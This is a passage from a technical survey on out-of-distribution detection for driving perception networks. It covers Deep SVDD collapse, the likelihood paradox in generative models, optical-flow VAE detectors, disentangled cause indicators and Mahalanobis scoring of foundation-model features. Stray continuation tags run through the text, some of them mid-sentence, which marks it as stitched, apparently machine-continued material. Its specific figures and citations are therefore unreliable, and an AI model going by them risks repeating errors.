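The remedy is to remove the bias terms, use activation functions such as ReLU that have no upper limit, and fix the centre before training. Cai and Koutsoukos did this for the braking camera. They trained an ordinary autoencoder for 350 passes through the data and copied its encoder's weights into the new network. They then set the centre c to the average output for the training images and trained with the Deep SVDD loss for another 250 passes. Of 200 test episodes, 92 had rain beyond the training range, and both this detector and their VAE detector caught all 92. The detectors made so few errors that the test gives little reason to prefer either score.

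Ruff and colleagues ran a harder comparison on small images from ten classes, treating each class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. On handwritten digits, Deep SVDD had an average AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.90 for an autoencoder's reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Deep SVDD averaged 0.65 and the autoencoder 0.59. A much older method, which estimates density after a linear compression of the pixels, also averaged 0.65 on the photographs. The older method did particularly well on frogs and deer, whose pictures have similar overall colours. On 290 images of stop signs, 20 of them altered to deceive a network, Deep SVDD scored 0.80 and the autoencoder 0.79, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

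Even if the sphere does not collapse, it can fit the data poorly. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) found a large empty space inside a sphere learned by Deep SVDD. An OOD image that lands there is close to the centre and scores as normal, although no training image is near it. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds that Deep SVDD sets the centre and radius by rules of thumb, so they may be far from the best values. It also finds Deep SVDD's decisions hard to explain.

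Other researchers have changed the loss so that collapse no longer minimises it. *DASVDD* (2021) adds a reconstruction error, which is high when the output is constant, so it can learn the centre during training. A poor choice of weight between the two parts of the loss lets one of them dominate.

Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, found a more principled answer in normalizing flows, which transform data reversibly. They studied flows that stretch or shrink volume by the same factor D everywhere. Training such a flow to give the data a high density amounts to minimising

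E ‖φ(x) − c‖² − log D.

This is the Deep SVDD distance with a different penalty. As the network's outputs converge to one point, D approaches zero and −log D grows without limit, so collapse becomes the worst solution instead of the best. Training can still go wrong by making D too large, so the researchers add another penalty to limit it.

### When unfamiliar images look more probable

The result of Abu Zaid and colleagues links distance to likelihood, the density that a trained model assigns to an input. In 1994, Bishop suggested flagging inputs with a low likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that this method could fail badly, as it did with the images of clothing and digits that Kirichenko and colleagues later studied.

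"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on pictures of house numbers from SVHN. It measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39, so the model assigned the house numbers a much higher likelihood. A VAE and a model that generates images pixel by pixel gave the same ordering. Averaging five separately trained flows did not help, and the problem was present throughout training. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the photographs.

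Nalisnick and colleagues attributed this to the spread of the pixel values. The house numbers have roughly the same average as the photographs but vary less, so they "sit inside" the photographs' distribution, where the density is high. Turning images greyer raised their likelihood, and the most probable inputs were images of a single colour, at 0.59 bits.

A standard normal distribution in many dimensions is densest at the origin, but random draws almost never land near it because the region around it has so little volume. In d dimensions, the logarithm of the density at z is −½‖z‖² plus a constant. A random draw has ‖z‖² close to d, so the log density is about d/2 higher at the origin than at a typical draw. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and the difference is about 1,536. Most draws fall in a thin shell about 55 from the origin. The same geometry explains why the one-sided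 threshold misses encodings close to a VAE's prior.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2019) therefore proposed checking whether likelihoods are typical of the training data, so that unusually high values also count as suspicious. This detected several of the OOD datasets that likelihood alone had missed, but it cannot help when the likelihoods of the OOD and training data overlap.

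Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem gave a more general explanation in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021). Let P be the distribution of the training data, Q the distribution of the OOD data, and p the model. The average log-likelihood of P minus that of Q equals

KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P),

where H is entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable the data are. A good model makes KL(P ‖ p) small. If the OOD images are much simpler than the training images, however, H(Q) − H(P) can be negative enough to outweigh KL(Q ‖ p), and the ordering reverses. This can happen even with a perfect model, so better training alone will not cure it. The tendency of flows to learn local regularities, which Kirichenko and colleagues identified, makes matters worse by giving any smooth image a high density.

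Most fixes try to remove the effect of an image's simplicity on its likelihood. One subtracts the log-likelihood under a second model that has learned only background patterns. Another uses the size of the compressed image file as a measure of complexity. Others compare the likelihoods from several models, or measure how much an image's likelihood rises when the model adapts to it. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that these methods all still reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers. Some also require a lot of computation for a vehicle, since they need several models or more than a dozen samples for each image.

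Newer models still have this problem. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels, and it too assigned higher likelihood to the house-number images than to CIFAR-10 images. Likelihood worked well, however, on features from pretrained networks. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows detected OOD images better than fully trained ones in most cases.

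Li and colleagues argue that density alone cannot tell engineers how likely an input is to be OOD. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine. In their example, normal data have mean 0, OOD data have mean 2, and both have variance 1. A perfect model of the normal data peaks at 0 and assigns the same density to −2 and 2, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the model's peak far to the left makes it fit the data very badly, but its OOD scores then rise steadily from left to right and the AUROC increases to 0.92. Choosing which way to move the peak requires knowing on which side the OOD data lie.

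Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, add random noise to each image before computing its likelihood, adding more when the image is less similar to stored training features. The noise makes unfamiliar images more complex, and on ten pairs of datasets they correctly received lower likelihoods than familiar ones. But the method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, so the useful information must come from the comparison with stored features, and the flow does little more than measure the noise. The likelihood of raw pixels is still not a safe score on its own.

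### Changing the input, the prior and the score

Feng and colleagues addressed several of these weaknesses with three changes to VAE detection for driving. They used Synthia and a small part of nuScenes, a dataset of real city driving.

The detector uses optical flow instead of the camera image. Optical flow is an estimate of how far each part of the picture has moved between frames, so seven consecutive frames give six estimates. One encoder compresses the horizontal motion in these estimates into 12 latent numbers, and another does the same for the vertical motion. The score is the total divergence of these latents from the prior. Optical flow discards much of the scenery, so a new background should cause fewer alarms, while a car swerving into the lane still stands out.

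The researchers set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of the OOD cases and measured precision, the share of alarms that were correct:

| Test condition | Reconstruction error | Divergence, camera images | Divergence, optical flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual motion, Synthia | 0.397 | 0.413 | 0.483 |
| Simulated rain, Synthia | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.961 |
| Rain added to images, Synthia | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.969 |
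| Rain added to images, nuScenes | 0.653 | 0.504 | 0.713 |

The improvement on simulated images is large, but the results on real images are weaker. The nuScenes test had equal numbers of rainy and normal images, so the optical-flow detector's precision of 0.713 means it flagged about 38% of the normal ones. The divergence detector on camera images flagged about 94%. Reconstruction error had a slightly higher AUROC than optical flow in this test, 0.871 against 0.834. Feng and colleagues suspect that white rain shows up better against the darker nuScenes images.

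Their next change was to fit the prior to the data. Motion values in ordinary driving cluster tightly around zero, so the researchers estimated the prior's variance from the training set and got 0.01 for horizontal and 0.005 for vertical motion in Synthia. The Kullback–Leibler divergence divides by this variance, which makes training unstable when the variance is tiny. They replaced it with the squared Wasserstein distance, which for one latent number is

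(μ_q − μ_p)² + (σ_q − σ_p)²,

where q marks the encoding and p the prior. For unusual motion in Synthia, the new distance raised precision from 0.483 to 0.667, and the fitted prior raised it further to 0.826. The new distance alone made the detection of added rain much worse, and the fitted prior restored most of the loss.

Optical flow is of little use in poor visibility, so the third change corrects the reconstruction error for these conditions. The researchers compare an image's entropy with the training average and increase the score of images with lower entropy. (Their printed formula takes the minimum of 1 and the ratio of average to image entropy, but increasing the score requires the maximum.) Precision rose from 0.542 to 0.706 for darkened Synthia images and from 0.634 to 0.788 for fog in nuScenes. It did not improve for fog in Synthia, where the images were very bright, or for rain,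 which hardly changes the entropy.

Feng and colleagues also trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on the other. The optical-flow detector's AUROC fell by at most 0.064, while the two older detectors, which use camera images, scored around or below 0.5 in six of eight tests. This is good evidence that optical flow depends less on the scenery. The evidence that the older detectors were faulty is weaker, because images from another dataset are outside their training distribution, and Feng and colleagues counted alarms on them as errors.

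The nuScenes results may also overstate how well all the detectors work. The researchers tested on the first 48 frames of each of ten videos and trained on the rest of the same videos, so the test scenes were not new. A detector that uses only motion also cannot flag an unfamiliar road sign, or the painted lines that misled the steering network in CARLA.

### Choosing a score

| Score | When to choose it | What to check |
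|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | The expected changes add visible structure, and there is time to run a decoder | Whether smooth, dark or foggy images score too low, and whether small objects affect the score at all |
| Reconstruction error corrected for entropy | Darkness or fog is a main concern | Bright fog, and rain that leaves the entropy unchanged |
| Divergence from the prior | The input already isolates what matters, such as motion, and only an encoder will fit on the hardware | Unusually low scores as well as high ones, and whether the prior matches the training encodings |
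| Distance from the hypersphere centre | One fast score for the whole image is enough, with no need to explain the alarm | Whether the outputs have collapsed, and whether OOD images land in empty parts of the sphere |
| Likelihood of raw pixels | Only as a baseline for comparison | Whether simple images score as more probable than the training data |

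## Finding which condition changed

A car can use a single score to detect that an image is unfamiliar but not to find out why, and the right response often depends on the reason. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that in heavy rain the car could switch to a controller that uses radar or lidar instead of the camera. On an unfamiliar type of road, radar would help little, but driving more slowly might. *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2022) gives the example of a driving network trained only on dry city streets. On a rural road, the car should return control to a human driver if nobody has analysed the hazards there. In rain, switching to a more cautious network may be safer than handing control to an inattentive driver.

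Ramakrishna and colleagues look for the changed condition within one latent vector, because training a separate detector for each condition would take much more memory. The nuScenes driving dataset has 38 labels for the contents of a scene, and they project that 38 VAEs would need 136.8 GB, compared with about 11 GB for their single network.

### Disentanglement

A latent space is disentangled if each latent variable, meaning each number in the latent vector, responds to only one property of the scene. These properties, called generative factors, include rain, brightness and the type of road. In the telephone example, a disentangled form would have one blank for rain and another for brightness.

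Training an ordinary VAE does little to make it represent rain and brightness with separate latent variables. Its standard normal prior is unchanged by rotation, so one could rotate the latent space until two variables each mixed rain and brightness. A decoder that reversed the rotation would still produce the same images with the same probabilities. The training images alone therefore do not determine which variable should represent rain. Disentanglement needs either some supervision or a built-in assumption about the model or the data.

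The β-VAE relies on such an assumption. It puts an extra weight β on the divergence term, which penalizes the encoder more heavily for storing information. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) explains that the encoder must then keep only what most improves the reconstruction. This is meant to leave a few active variables, each representing a separate factor. Too high a β also removes useful detail, a trade-off that *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) describes for images of galaxies. Thin streaks of rain may be among the first details lost, since they add little to the squared error. Ramakrishna and colleagues aim only for partial disentanglement, in which a few variables hold most of the information about the factors.

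### The mutual information gap

*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced a measure called the mutual information gap (MIG). Let H(f) be the entropy of a factor f, which is the uncertainty about its value before anyone consults the latent vector. The mutual information between a latent variable z and the factor is

I(z; f) = H(f) − H(f|z),

the part of that uncertainty that knowing z removes. If z₁ is the variable with the most information about f, and z₂ is the runner-up, then for K factors

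MIG = (1/K) Σ_f [I(z₁; f) − I(z₂; f)] / H(f).

The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose half the images show light rain and half show heavy rain, so H(f) is 1 bit. If one variable always reveals the rain level and the others carry no information about it, the gap is 1. If two variables each always reveal it, the gap is 0, even though the rain level is easy to read from either.

A high MIG does not guarantee that different factors are encoded in different variables. *FAVAE* (2019) points out that the MIG can also be high when one variable holds the information about every factor. That variable would respond to both rain and brightness, so it could not show which had changed.

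### From training images to a named cause

Ramakrishna and colleagues tested their method in CARLA on a car steered by a neural network at a constant 0.5 m/s. They recorded eight training scenes of 750 images each, and used 4,000 of the images for training and the other 2,000 for calibration. Since 4,000 is not a multiple of 750, at least one scene must have supplied images to both sets.

The method first divides the training data into partitions so that one factor varies more than the others in each. The rain partition contained three scenes, with rain settings of 5, 40 and 50. The brightness partition contained three more, with brightness settings of 9, 25 and 40.

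The researchers then search for the β and number of latent variables, n, that give the highest MIG. Each trial requires training a new network, so they save time by using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and next tries the pair with the largest expected improvement. They searched β from 1 to 5 and n from 30 to 200, and arrived at β = 1.4 and n = 30 after about 14 hours. An exhaustive search of 360 pairs found the same values but took more than a week. Because 30 was the smallest n in the search, a smaller latent space might have scored higher.

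The researchers next find the variables that respond to each factor. For every image, they compute each variable's divergence from the standard normal prior, then the absolute change in that divergence between consecutive images. They average these changes over each scene and compute the variance of the averages across the scenes in each partition. The detector uses the four variables with the highest variance in each partition. The two partitions shared three of their top four, so the CARLA detector used five variables in total.

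The top variable in each partition becomes the indicator for that factor, with variable 2 for rain and variable 25 for brightness. While the car drives, the average divergence of the five variables is the main nonconformity score for the whole image, and each indicator also has its own score. The system accumulates evidence from each score over 20 images. If the main score and the rain indicator both trigger an alarm, the system identifies rain as the cause. If only the main score triggers one, the cause is something other than rain or brightness.

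### Results in simulation

The researchers used five 20-second test scenes of 260 images each. One stayed within the training conditions. In three others, rain, brightness or both rose above 50, the upper limit of the training range, after two seconds. The last scene had familiar weather but a new road.

The paper reports the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of OOD images that the detector catches). Its "minimum sensitivity" is the detector's recall for the factor it detects worst.

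| How the researchers chose β and n | β | Variables in the detector | F1 | Minimum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian search for the highest MIG | 1.4 | 5 of 30 | 96.98% | 96% |
| Bayesian search using the VAE's training loss | 1.0 | 5 of 30 | 95.83% | 63% |
| The same, without selecting variables | 1.0 | All 30 | 85.89% | 73% |
| Random search for the highest MIG | 1.5 | 5 of 40 | 80.75% | 35% |

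Most of the improvement in F1 came from selecting variables, which alone raised it by about ten points with β = 1 (an ordinary VAE). The search for a high MIG added only one more point but greatly improved minimum sensitivity. The result is fragile, since a slightly different β and ten more variables gave a much worse detector (last row). *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026) also found that the performance of β-VAEs on medical images varied with the random seed used in training. A team using this method should therefore train several networks before trusting one.

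In the runs that Ramakrishna and colleagues plotted, the indicators identified the right cause in all three scenes with changed rain or brightness. On the new road, the main score raised an alarm at once and both indicators correctly stayed below their thresholds. Over 20 runs, the method ruled out rain and brightness on the new road with a reported precision of 46%. The baselines were Deep SVDD networks and VAEs that each covered one factor, used alone or in pairs. Their precision was about 1%, and they raised alarms about rain or brightness when only the road had changed. The improvement is large, but 46% is too low for choosing between radar and a slower speed.

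The meaning of the 46% is also uncertain because the paper swaps the formulas for precision and recall. If the researchers used the formulas as printed, the 46% is what is normally called recall, meaning that the method gave the right answer for 46% of the images that called for it. The swap does not change F1, which treats precision and recall alike, but it matters for minimum sensitivity because the 96% might be the share of alarms that were correct rather than the share of changed images that the detector caught.

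The test was also easy in some respects. The car moved about 4 cm between images, so consecutive images were almost identical, and rain and brightness jumped abruptly past their limits.

### A small trial on real images

Ramakrishna and colleagues also tried the method on nuImages, a collection of real driving photographs derived from nuScenes. They trained on four scenes that contained both traffic and pedestrians, then tested on a 70-image sequence in which one or the other was missing. The detector flagged 65 of the 70 images, missing only the first five while it was still accumulating evidence. On a normal sequence of 30 images it raised no false alarms, although the traffic indicator wrongly responded to two images.

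The pedestrian indicator flagged all but the first nine images of the test sequence. It is impossible to tell whether the traffic indicator worked, because the paper describes the same sequence in two conflicting ways. It says that traffic is within the training range for most images, which would make the indicator correct not to flag them, but also that there is almost no traffic, which should have triggered it. Since all 70 images come from one short sequence, the trial amounts to a single example of successful detection. The researchers call the results preliminary and say that real datasets rarely contain similar scenes that differ in only one factor.

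### How disentangled were the variables?

The best MIG in the CARLA experiment was 0.0018, and the network for nuImages reached 0.0006. MIG ranges from 0 to 1, so both values indicate almost no disentanglement. In CARLA, the gap between the most informative latent variable for a factor and the second most informative averaged less than 0.2% of the factor's entropy. *Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning for Perception Based Networks*, a short forerunner of the study, reported a best MIG of 0.000072 but described one variable as encoding only rain and another as encoding only illumination.

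The scores that the researchers used to select variables also suggest that each indicator responds to both rain and brightness. Variable 2, the rain indicator, scored 0.09 in the rain partition and 0.07 in the brightness partition. Variable 25, the brightness indicator, scored 0.16 for brightness and had the second-highest score for rain, 0.06. The indicators may still have worked in the test scenes because the researchers tuned the alarm thresholds over several trial runs.

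The selection procedure is indirect. The paper lists a single rain setting for each training scene, so the changes from one image to the next come from moving scenery, falling drops and other differences between neighbouring images, not from a change in the rain setting. The procedure can also overlook a useful variable, because the divergence depends on the square of the mean. For example, a variable with a mean of −1 in dim scenes and +1 in bright ones has the same divergence in both if its spread is also the same.

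A variable that matches the prior for every image carries no information, so Ramakrishna and colleagues are mistaken when they describe the informative variables as the ones near the prior. The forerunner correctly describes informative variables as having higher divergence. The mistake does not invalidate the selection, which uses changes in divergence rather than closeness to the prior, but it makes the paper's plots of the latent space a poor guide to which variables matter.

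Rahiminasab and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the β-VAE method, later retested it on different CARLA images. The training images came from two simulated towns in low and moderate rain. The test added a third town, as well as images with heavy rain or none. The method selected the same variable, number 125, for both rain and town. Its AUROC was 0.7 for rain but 0.25 for town, so it tended to score images from the new town as more normal than images from the familiar ones.

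This is strong evidence that the method can fail to separate causes, but the comparison was not entirely fair. The retest searched β only from 2 to 10, which excluded the value of 1.4 that worked best in the original study.

### Assigning the variables before training

Rahiminasab and colleagues instead propose deciding in advance which variable will represent each factor. They assigned variable 3 to rain and variable 6 to the town, then trained a VAE on groups of images that differed in only one of the two factors. This is weak supervision because the training uses the groups and does not need a detailed label for each image.

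The researchers add two rules to the VAE's loss for each factor. The adaptation rule penalises the network if the factor changes but the distribution of its assigned variable does not. The isolation rule penalises changes in any other variable. For example, when the rain level differs between two groups, variable 3 should change and the other 29 should stay the same. They express the rules in fuzzy logic, where a rule can be partly true, because they do not expect complete disentanglement.

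At run time, the method finds the clusters that the calibration images form along each assigned variable, instead of measuring distance from the prior. It flags a new image that is unlikely to belong to any of these clusters. This gave an AUROC of 0.98 for rain and 0.89 for the town.

The variables were also much better separated. Variable 3 had a mutual information of 0.36 with rain, compared with 0.01 for the next-highest variable. Variable 6 had a mutual information of 0.69 with the town, compared with 0.02 for the next-highest. Each factor took two equally common values in training, so its entropy was ln 2, or about 0.69. These figures imply a MIG of about 0.74, compared with about 0.01 for the retested β-VAE.

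However, a variable that separates known values well may still fail to detect new ones. In the same experiment, a competing method that learned from pairs of images also had a variable whose mutual information with the town was 0.69. That variable distinguished the two training towns perfectly, but its AUROC for detecting the third was only about 0.5. Engineers therefore need to test an indicator on values of the factor that were absent from training, even if its MIG is high.

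In *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) trained a smaller encoder for small onboard computers. It imitates the original's latent distributions while respecting versions of the adaptation and isolation rules. Removing half the neurons shrank the model from 12.4 to 4.37 MB, and the AUROC fell from 0.97 to about 0.86 for rain and from 0.88 to about 0.80 for the background. The researchers describe this as preserving performance, but for rain the smaller model rates a familiar image as more unusual than an unfamiliar one about 14% of the time, up from 3%. The guarantees limit the expected training losses on new data, not how often the system names the wrong cause.

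Both studies used simulated images and only two factors. Neither shows how the indicators would respond to a condition with no assigned variable, such as a dirty lens or snow.

### Finding the pixels that matter

A saliency map shows how strongly each part of an image influences a network's output. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, use these maps to make a detector concentrate on what matters to the network it monitors. For an image x with reconstruction x̂, the score becomes

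α = (1/HWC) Σ s (x − x̂)²,

where H and W are the image's height and width, C is the number of colour channels, and s is the influence of each pixel. The sum covers every pixel and channel. For Deep SVDD, they multiply the image by the map before passing it to the detector, and train the detector on images treated in the same way.

This reduces the effect of a badly reconstructed detail that the network ignores, such as the speed-limit sign in the braking simulation. It did not clearly reduce false alarms, which were already rare. With one group of settings, the VAE detector raised no false alarms with or without the maps, but the maps increased its average delay from 18.65 to 23.36 images, or by about a quarter of a second. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the later alarms better match the network's errors, which are still small when the rain has only just passed the training limit.

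A saliency map can show an engineer which part of the image caused an alarm, but not which condition changed. It also depends on the network that may be failing. If a braking network fails to respond to a pedestrian, the map gives the pedestrian little weight, and the detector may miss the pedestrian too.

### Newer ways to identify a cause

If engineers can list the likely conditions and collect examples of each, they can train a classifier to recognise them. *VLA-Scope* (2026) does this for a robot policy, using supervised classifiers to detect unfamiliar inputs and identify which of seven predefined changes is present. A separate predictor estimates the risk of failure. This approach is more direct than hoping that a latent variable will represent rain, but it cannot identify a change that the designers did not anticipate.

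Engineers can look for causes that nobody listed by comparing groups of recordings after the drives. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compares the latent vectors of real road tests from different weeks. The differences corresponded to changes such as more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that made the car slow down. The comparison can show a team what data to collect next, but it comes too late to choose a fallback during the drive.

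*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) looks for the cause of a failure among the variables that describe the environment, such as obstacle placement. It assumes that the system's behaviour varies only because of differences in the environment. This assumption is easier to satisfy in a simulator than on a road.

Engineers could also show the image to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, and ask what is unusual. The model could name a condition that no one had listed, but its answer may not be based on the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that models often gave confident driving recommendations even without an image. When a question contained a negation, the best model was right only 56.8% of the time. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an example of a model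 changing its answer when the camera image is degraded, which is when the car would need an explanation. Before using such a model to choose a fallback, engineers should test it on images whose unusual condition is already known and check whether it gives the same answers without the images.

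## Using features from networks already trained

An encoder trained only on a team's own driving images can learn only what those images contain. Engineers can instead reuse a network that is already trained. A neural network computes intermediate vectors, called features, as it turns an image into an output, and a detector can use the features from one layer as its latent representation. Most detectors use the last layer before the output. The features can come from the perception network that the detector monitors or from a vision foundation model.

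### The monitored network or a foundation model

Using the monitored network's features takes almost no extra computation, since the car computes them anyway, and they mostly encode information relevant to the task. The braking network in the CARLA experiments has to encode the distance to the car ahead, but its training did not reward encoding the colour of the sky. A detector that uses its features should therefore raise few alarms about the sky. However, if every obstacle in the training images was a car, a fallen tree might produce almost the same features as an empty road, in which case both the braking network and the detector would miss it.

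A foundation model has learned to distinguish many more things, so the tree is more likely to change the model's features. However, the model contains no information about what the braking network relies on. Its features may change a lot when the car passes an unusual shop front, which does not matter for braking, and hardly at all when the braking network misjudges an ordinary-looking scene. The car also has to run a second large network. But the detector does not need access to the internals of the perception network, which may be proprietary, as Keser and colleagues point out.

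### Distances and densities

The simplest score is the distance from a new feature vector f to the mean μ of the training features. Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, although normal features vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

D(f) = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

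Suppose a feature vector has two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and a new image's vector differs from the mean by (2, 2). Its Euclidean distance from the mean is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, and its Mahalanobis distance is √((2/2)² + (2/0.5)²) = √17 ≈ 4.12. The second number contributes 16 of the 17 under the square root, because a difference of 2 is one standard deviation for the first number and four for the second.

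The covariance matrix also helps detect unusual combinations of feature values. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the displacements (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean length, 1.41. Their Mahalanobis lengths are 1.03 and 4.47, because the features normally rise and fall together.

For a network that sorts images into classes, the detector usually computes one mean per class and uses the distance to the nearest mean. This works best if the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced the method's uneven results to feature vectors whose lengths vary too much for that assumption. Dividing each vector by its length improved detection consistently across 44 networks.

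A single mean can also mislead if the training images form two clusters, such as day and night, because it lies between them, where there may be no training images. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by measuring the distance from f to the k-th closest training vector. It makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters, but the car has to store and search the training vectors. The vectors for the braking system's 8,160 training images would take up about 33 MB, at 1,024 four-byte numbers each. A fleet's millions of images would have to be reduced to a smaller set.

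Density models summarise the clusters instead of storing them. A Gaussian mixture model adds up K normal distributions,

p(f) = π₁N(f; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(f; μ_K, Σ_K),

where the weights π add up to 1, and the detector flags vectors with a low density. With one component, it ranks images exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. Each component has more than half a million parameters when f has 1,024 numbers, so a small training set gives poor estimates. A normalizing flow can fit more complicated shapes. Flows fail on raw pixels, but features leave out much of the local detail that causes the trouble there.

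### The driving benchmark

Keser and colleagues compared four foundation models as monitors for driving. CLIP learned to match images with captions, DINO and DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and Grounding DINO learned to find objects described in text. For most tests, the familiar images came from Cityscapes, which contains street scenes in German cities. The researchers' count of 12 datasets includes Cityscapes and four weather conditions from one collection. The others contain real or artificial obstacles, synthetic fog, rain and lens flare, or Indian roads.

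They also tested seven established detection methods on a segmentation network, which assigns a class such as road or person to every pixel. The table gives the AUROC first, then the share of OOD images the detector missed with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

| Features and score | Real obstacles | Inserted objects | Dense synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
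| Segmentation network, nearest neighbour | 0.68 / 78% | 0.49 / 91% | 0.57 / 88% | 0.42 / 94% |
| Segmentation network, size of gradients | 0.80 / 43% | 0.45 / 94% | 0.98 / 6% | 0.99 / 0% |
| Swin transformer trained on ImageNet, flow | 0.86 / 44% | 0.91 / 53% | 0.92 / 35% | 0.99 / 5% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50), flow | 0.82 / 52% | 0.92 / 57% | 0.86 / 53% | 0.95 / 16% |
| Grounding DINO (Swin transformer), flow | 0.95 / 16% | 0.99 / 2% | 1.00 / 0% | 1.00 / 2% |

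Grounding DINO with a flow gave the best results overall, but the flow mattered as much as the features. On the inserted objects, Grounding DINO's features reached an AUROC of only 0.61 when scored by similarity to the average training vector, and 0.76 with a Gaussian mixture. The largest CLIP network scored 0.93 or 0.94 with every method. Broader training did not always help, since a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, detected fog and rain better than CLIP's ResNet-50.

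The detector did worse on subtle changes. Grounding DINO with a flow missed 36% of images with light fog and 35% of real images from the rain set, which mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped. The obstacle results may also be too favourable. The real obstacles come from separate recordings, so a detector could respond to the place or the camera instead of the obstacle. A generative model added the artificial objects and may have left traces that a flow can detect.

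Keser and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Cityscapes, with latent vectors of 128 to 1,024 numbers. Distances and densities in these latent spaces gave AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.77 for real obstacles and at most 0.63 for synthetic rain. These are poor results for encoders trained from scratch on driving images, but the comparison used plain autoencoders and left out reconstruction error, so it does not directly test the VAE detectors from the braking experiments.

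The best model, the larger Grounding DINO encoder, was also the slowest. On a data-centre graphics card, it processed 16 full-resolution images a second, below the braking loop's rate of 20, while CLIP's ResNet-50 processed 64. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only every few frames or using smaller images. At 20 frames a second, a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar images would raise about one false alarm a second, so the detector would still need to combine evidence from several frames.

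Keser and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar images also cause more perception errors by running three segmentation networks, all trained on Cityscapes, on the Indian images. They measured accuracy as the overlap between the predicted and true regions, as a percentage of the total area the two cover, and averaged it over the classes. One network scored 43.6% on all the images, 46.9% on the more familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. The other two gained between 4 and 5 points from the same filtering.

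The networks therefore made more errors on less familiar images, but the relationship is modest, since rejecting three quarters of the images gained less than six points. The experiment tested only the ranking of the images, not the alarm. At the threshold used in the table, the detector would have flagged nearly every Indian image, including the quarter that the networks handled best.

### Two premises against feature distances

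Li and colleagues argue that feature-based scores cannot be reliable in general, whichever formula they use. Their first premise is that OOD and familiar inputs may have the same features, because a network can do its task without learning to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance had a near-chance AUROC of 0.537 on pictures of dogs because the features of dogs and cats overlapped.

To measure the overlap in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled features of both familiar and OOD images, which no real detector has. They used four networks trained on ImageNet, and the oracle still could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder OOD datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible. This is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. If OOD features surrounded the familiar ones, the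 oracle would fail, but a detector that measured distance from the centre of the familiar features would work.

The second premise is that even if OOD features differ from familiar ones, the directions that reveal the difference depend on the OOD data, which engineers do not have in advance. To test this, the researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to familiar and OOD features together. They kept whichever number of components (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best components differ from one OOD dataset to the next.

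Two refinements of the Mahalanobis distance try to discount irrelevant directions using familiar data alone. On the transformers, they gave little or no improvement.

Another of their experiments shows that even correcting for standard deviations can make detection worse. The researchers fitted normal distributions to the features of an ImageNet network, then gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into the Euclidean one. As they did, the model fitted the familiar features less well but got steadily better at detecting OOD images. In the two-number example above, the second number dominates the corrected distance even if it encodes only an irrelevant detail such as the texture of the tarmac.

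The network's confidence has the same problem as its features, because the network computes its confidence from them. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three OOD datasets, using the highest class probability as the score. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average.

### Does broader training answer the argument?

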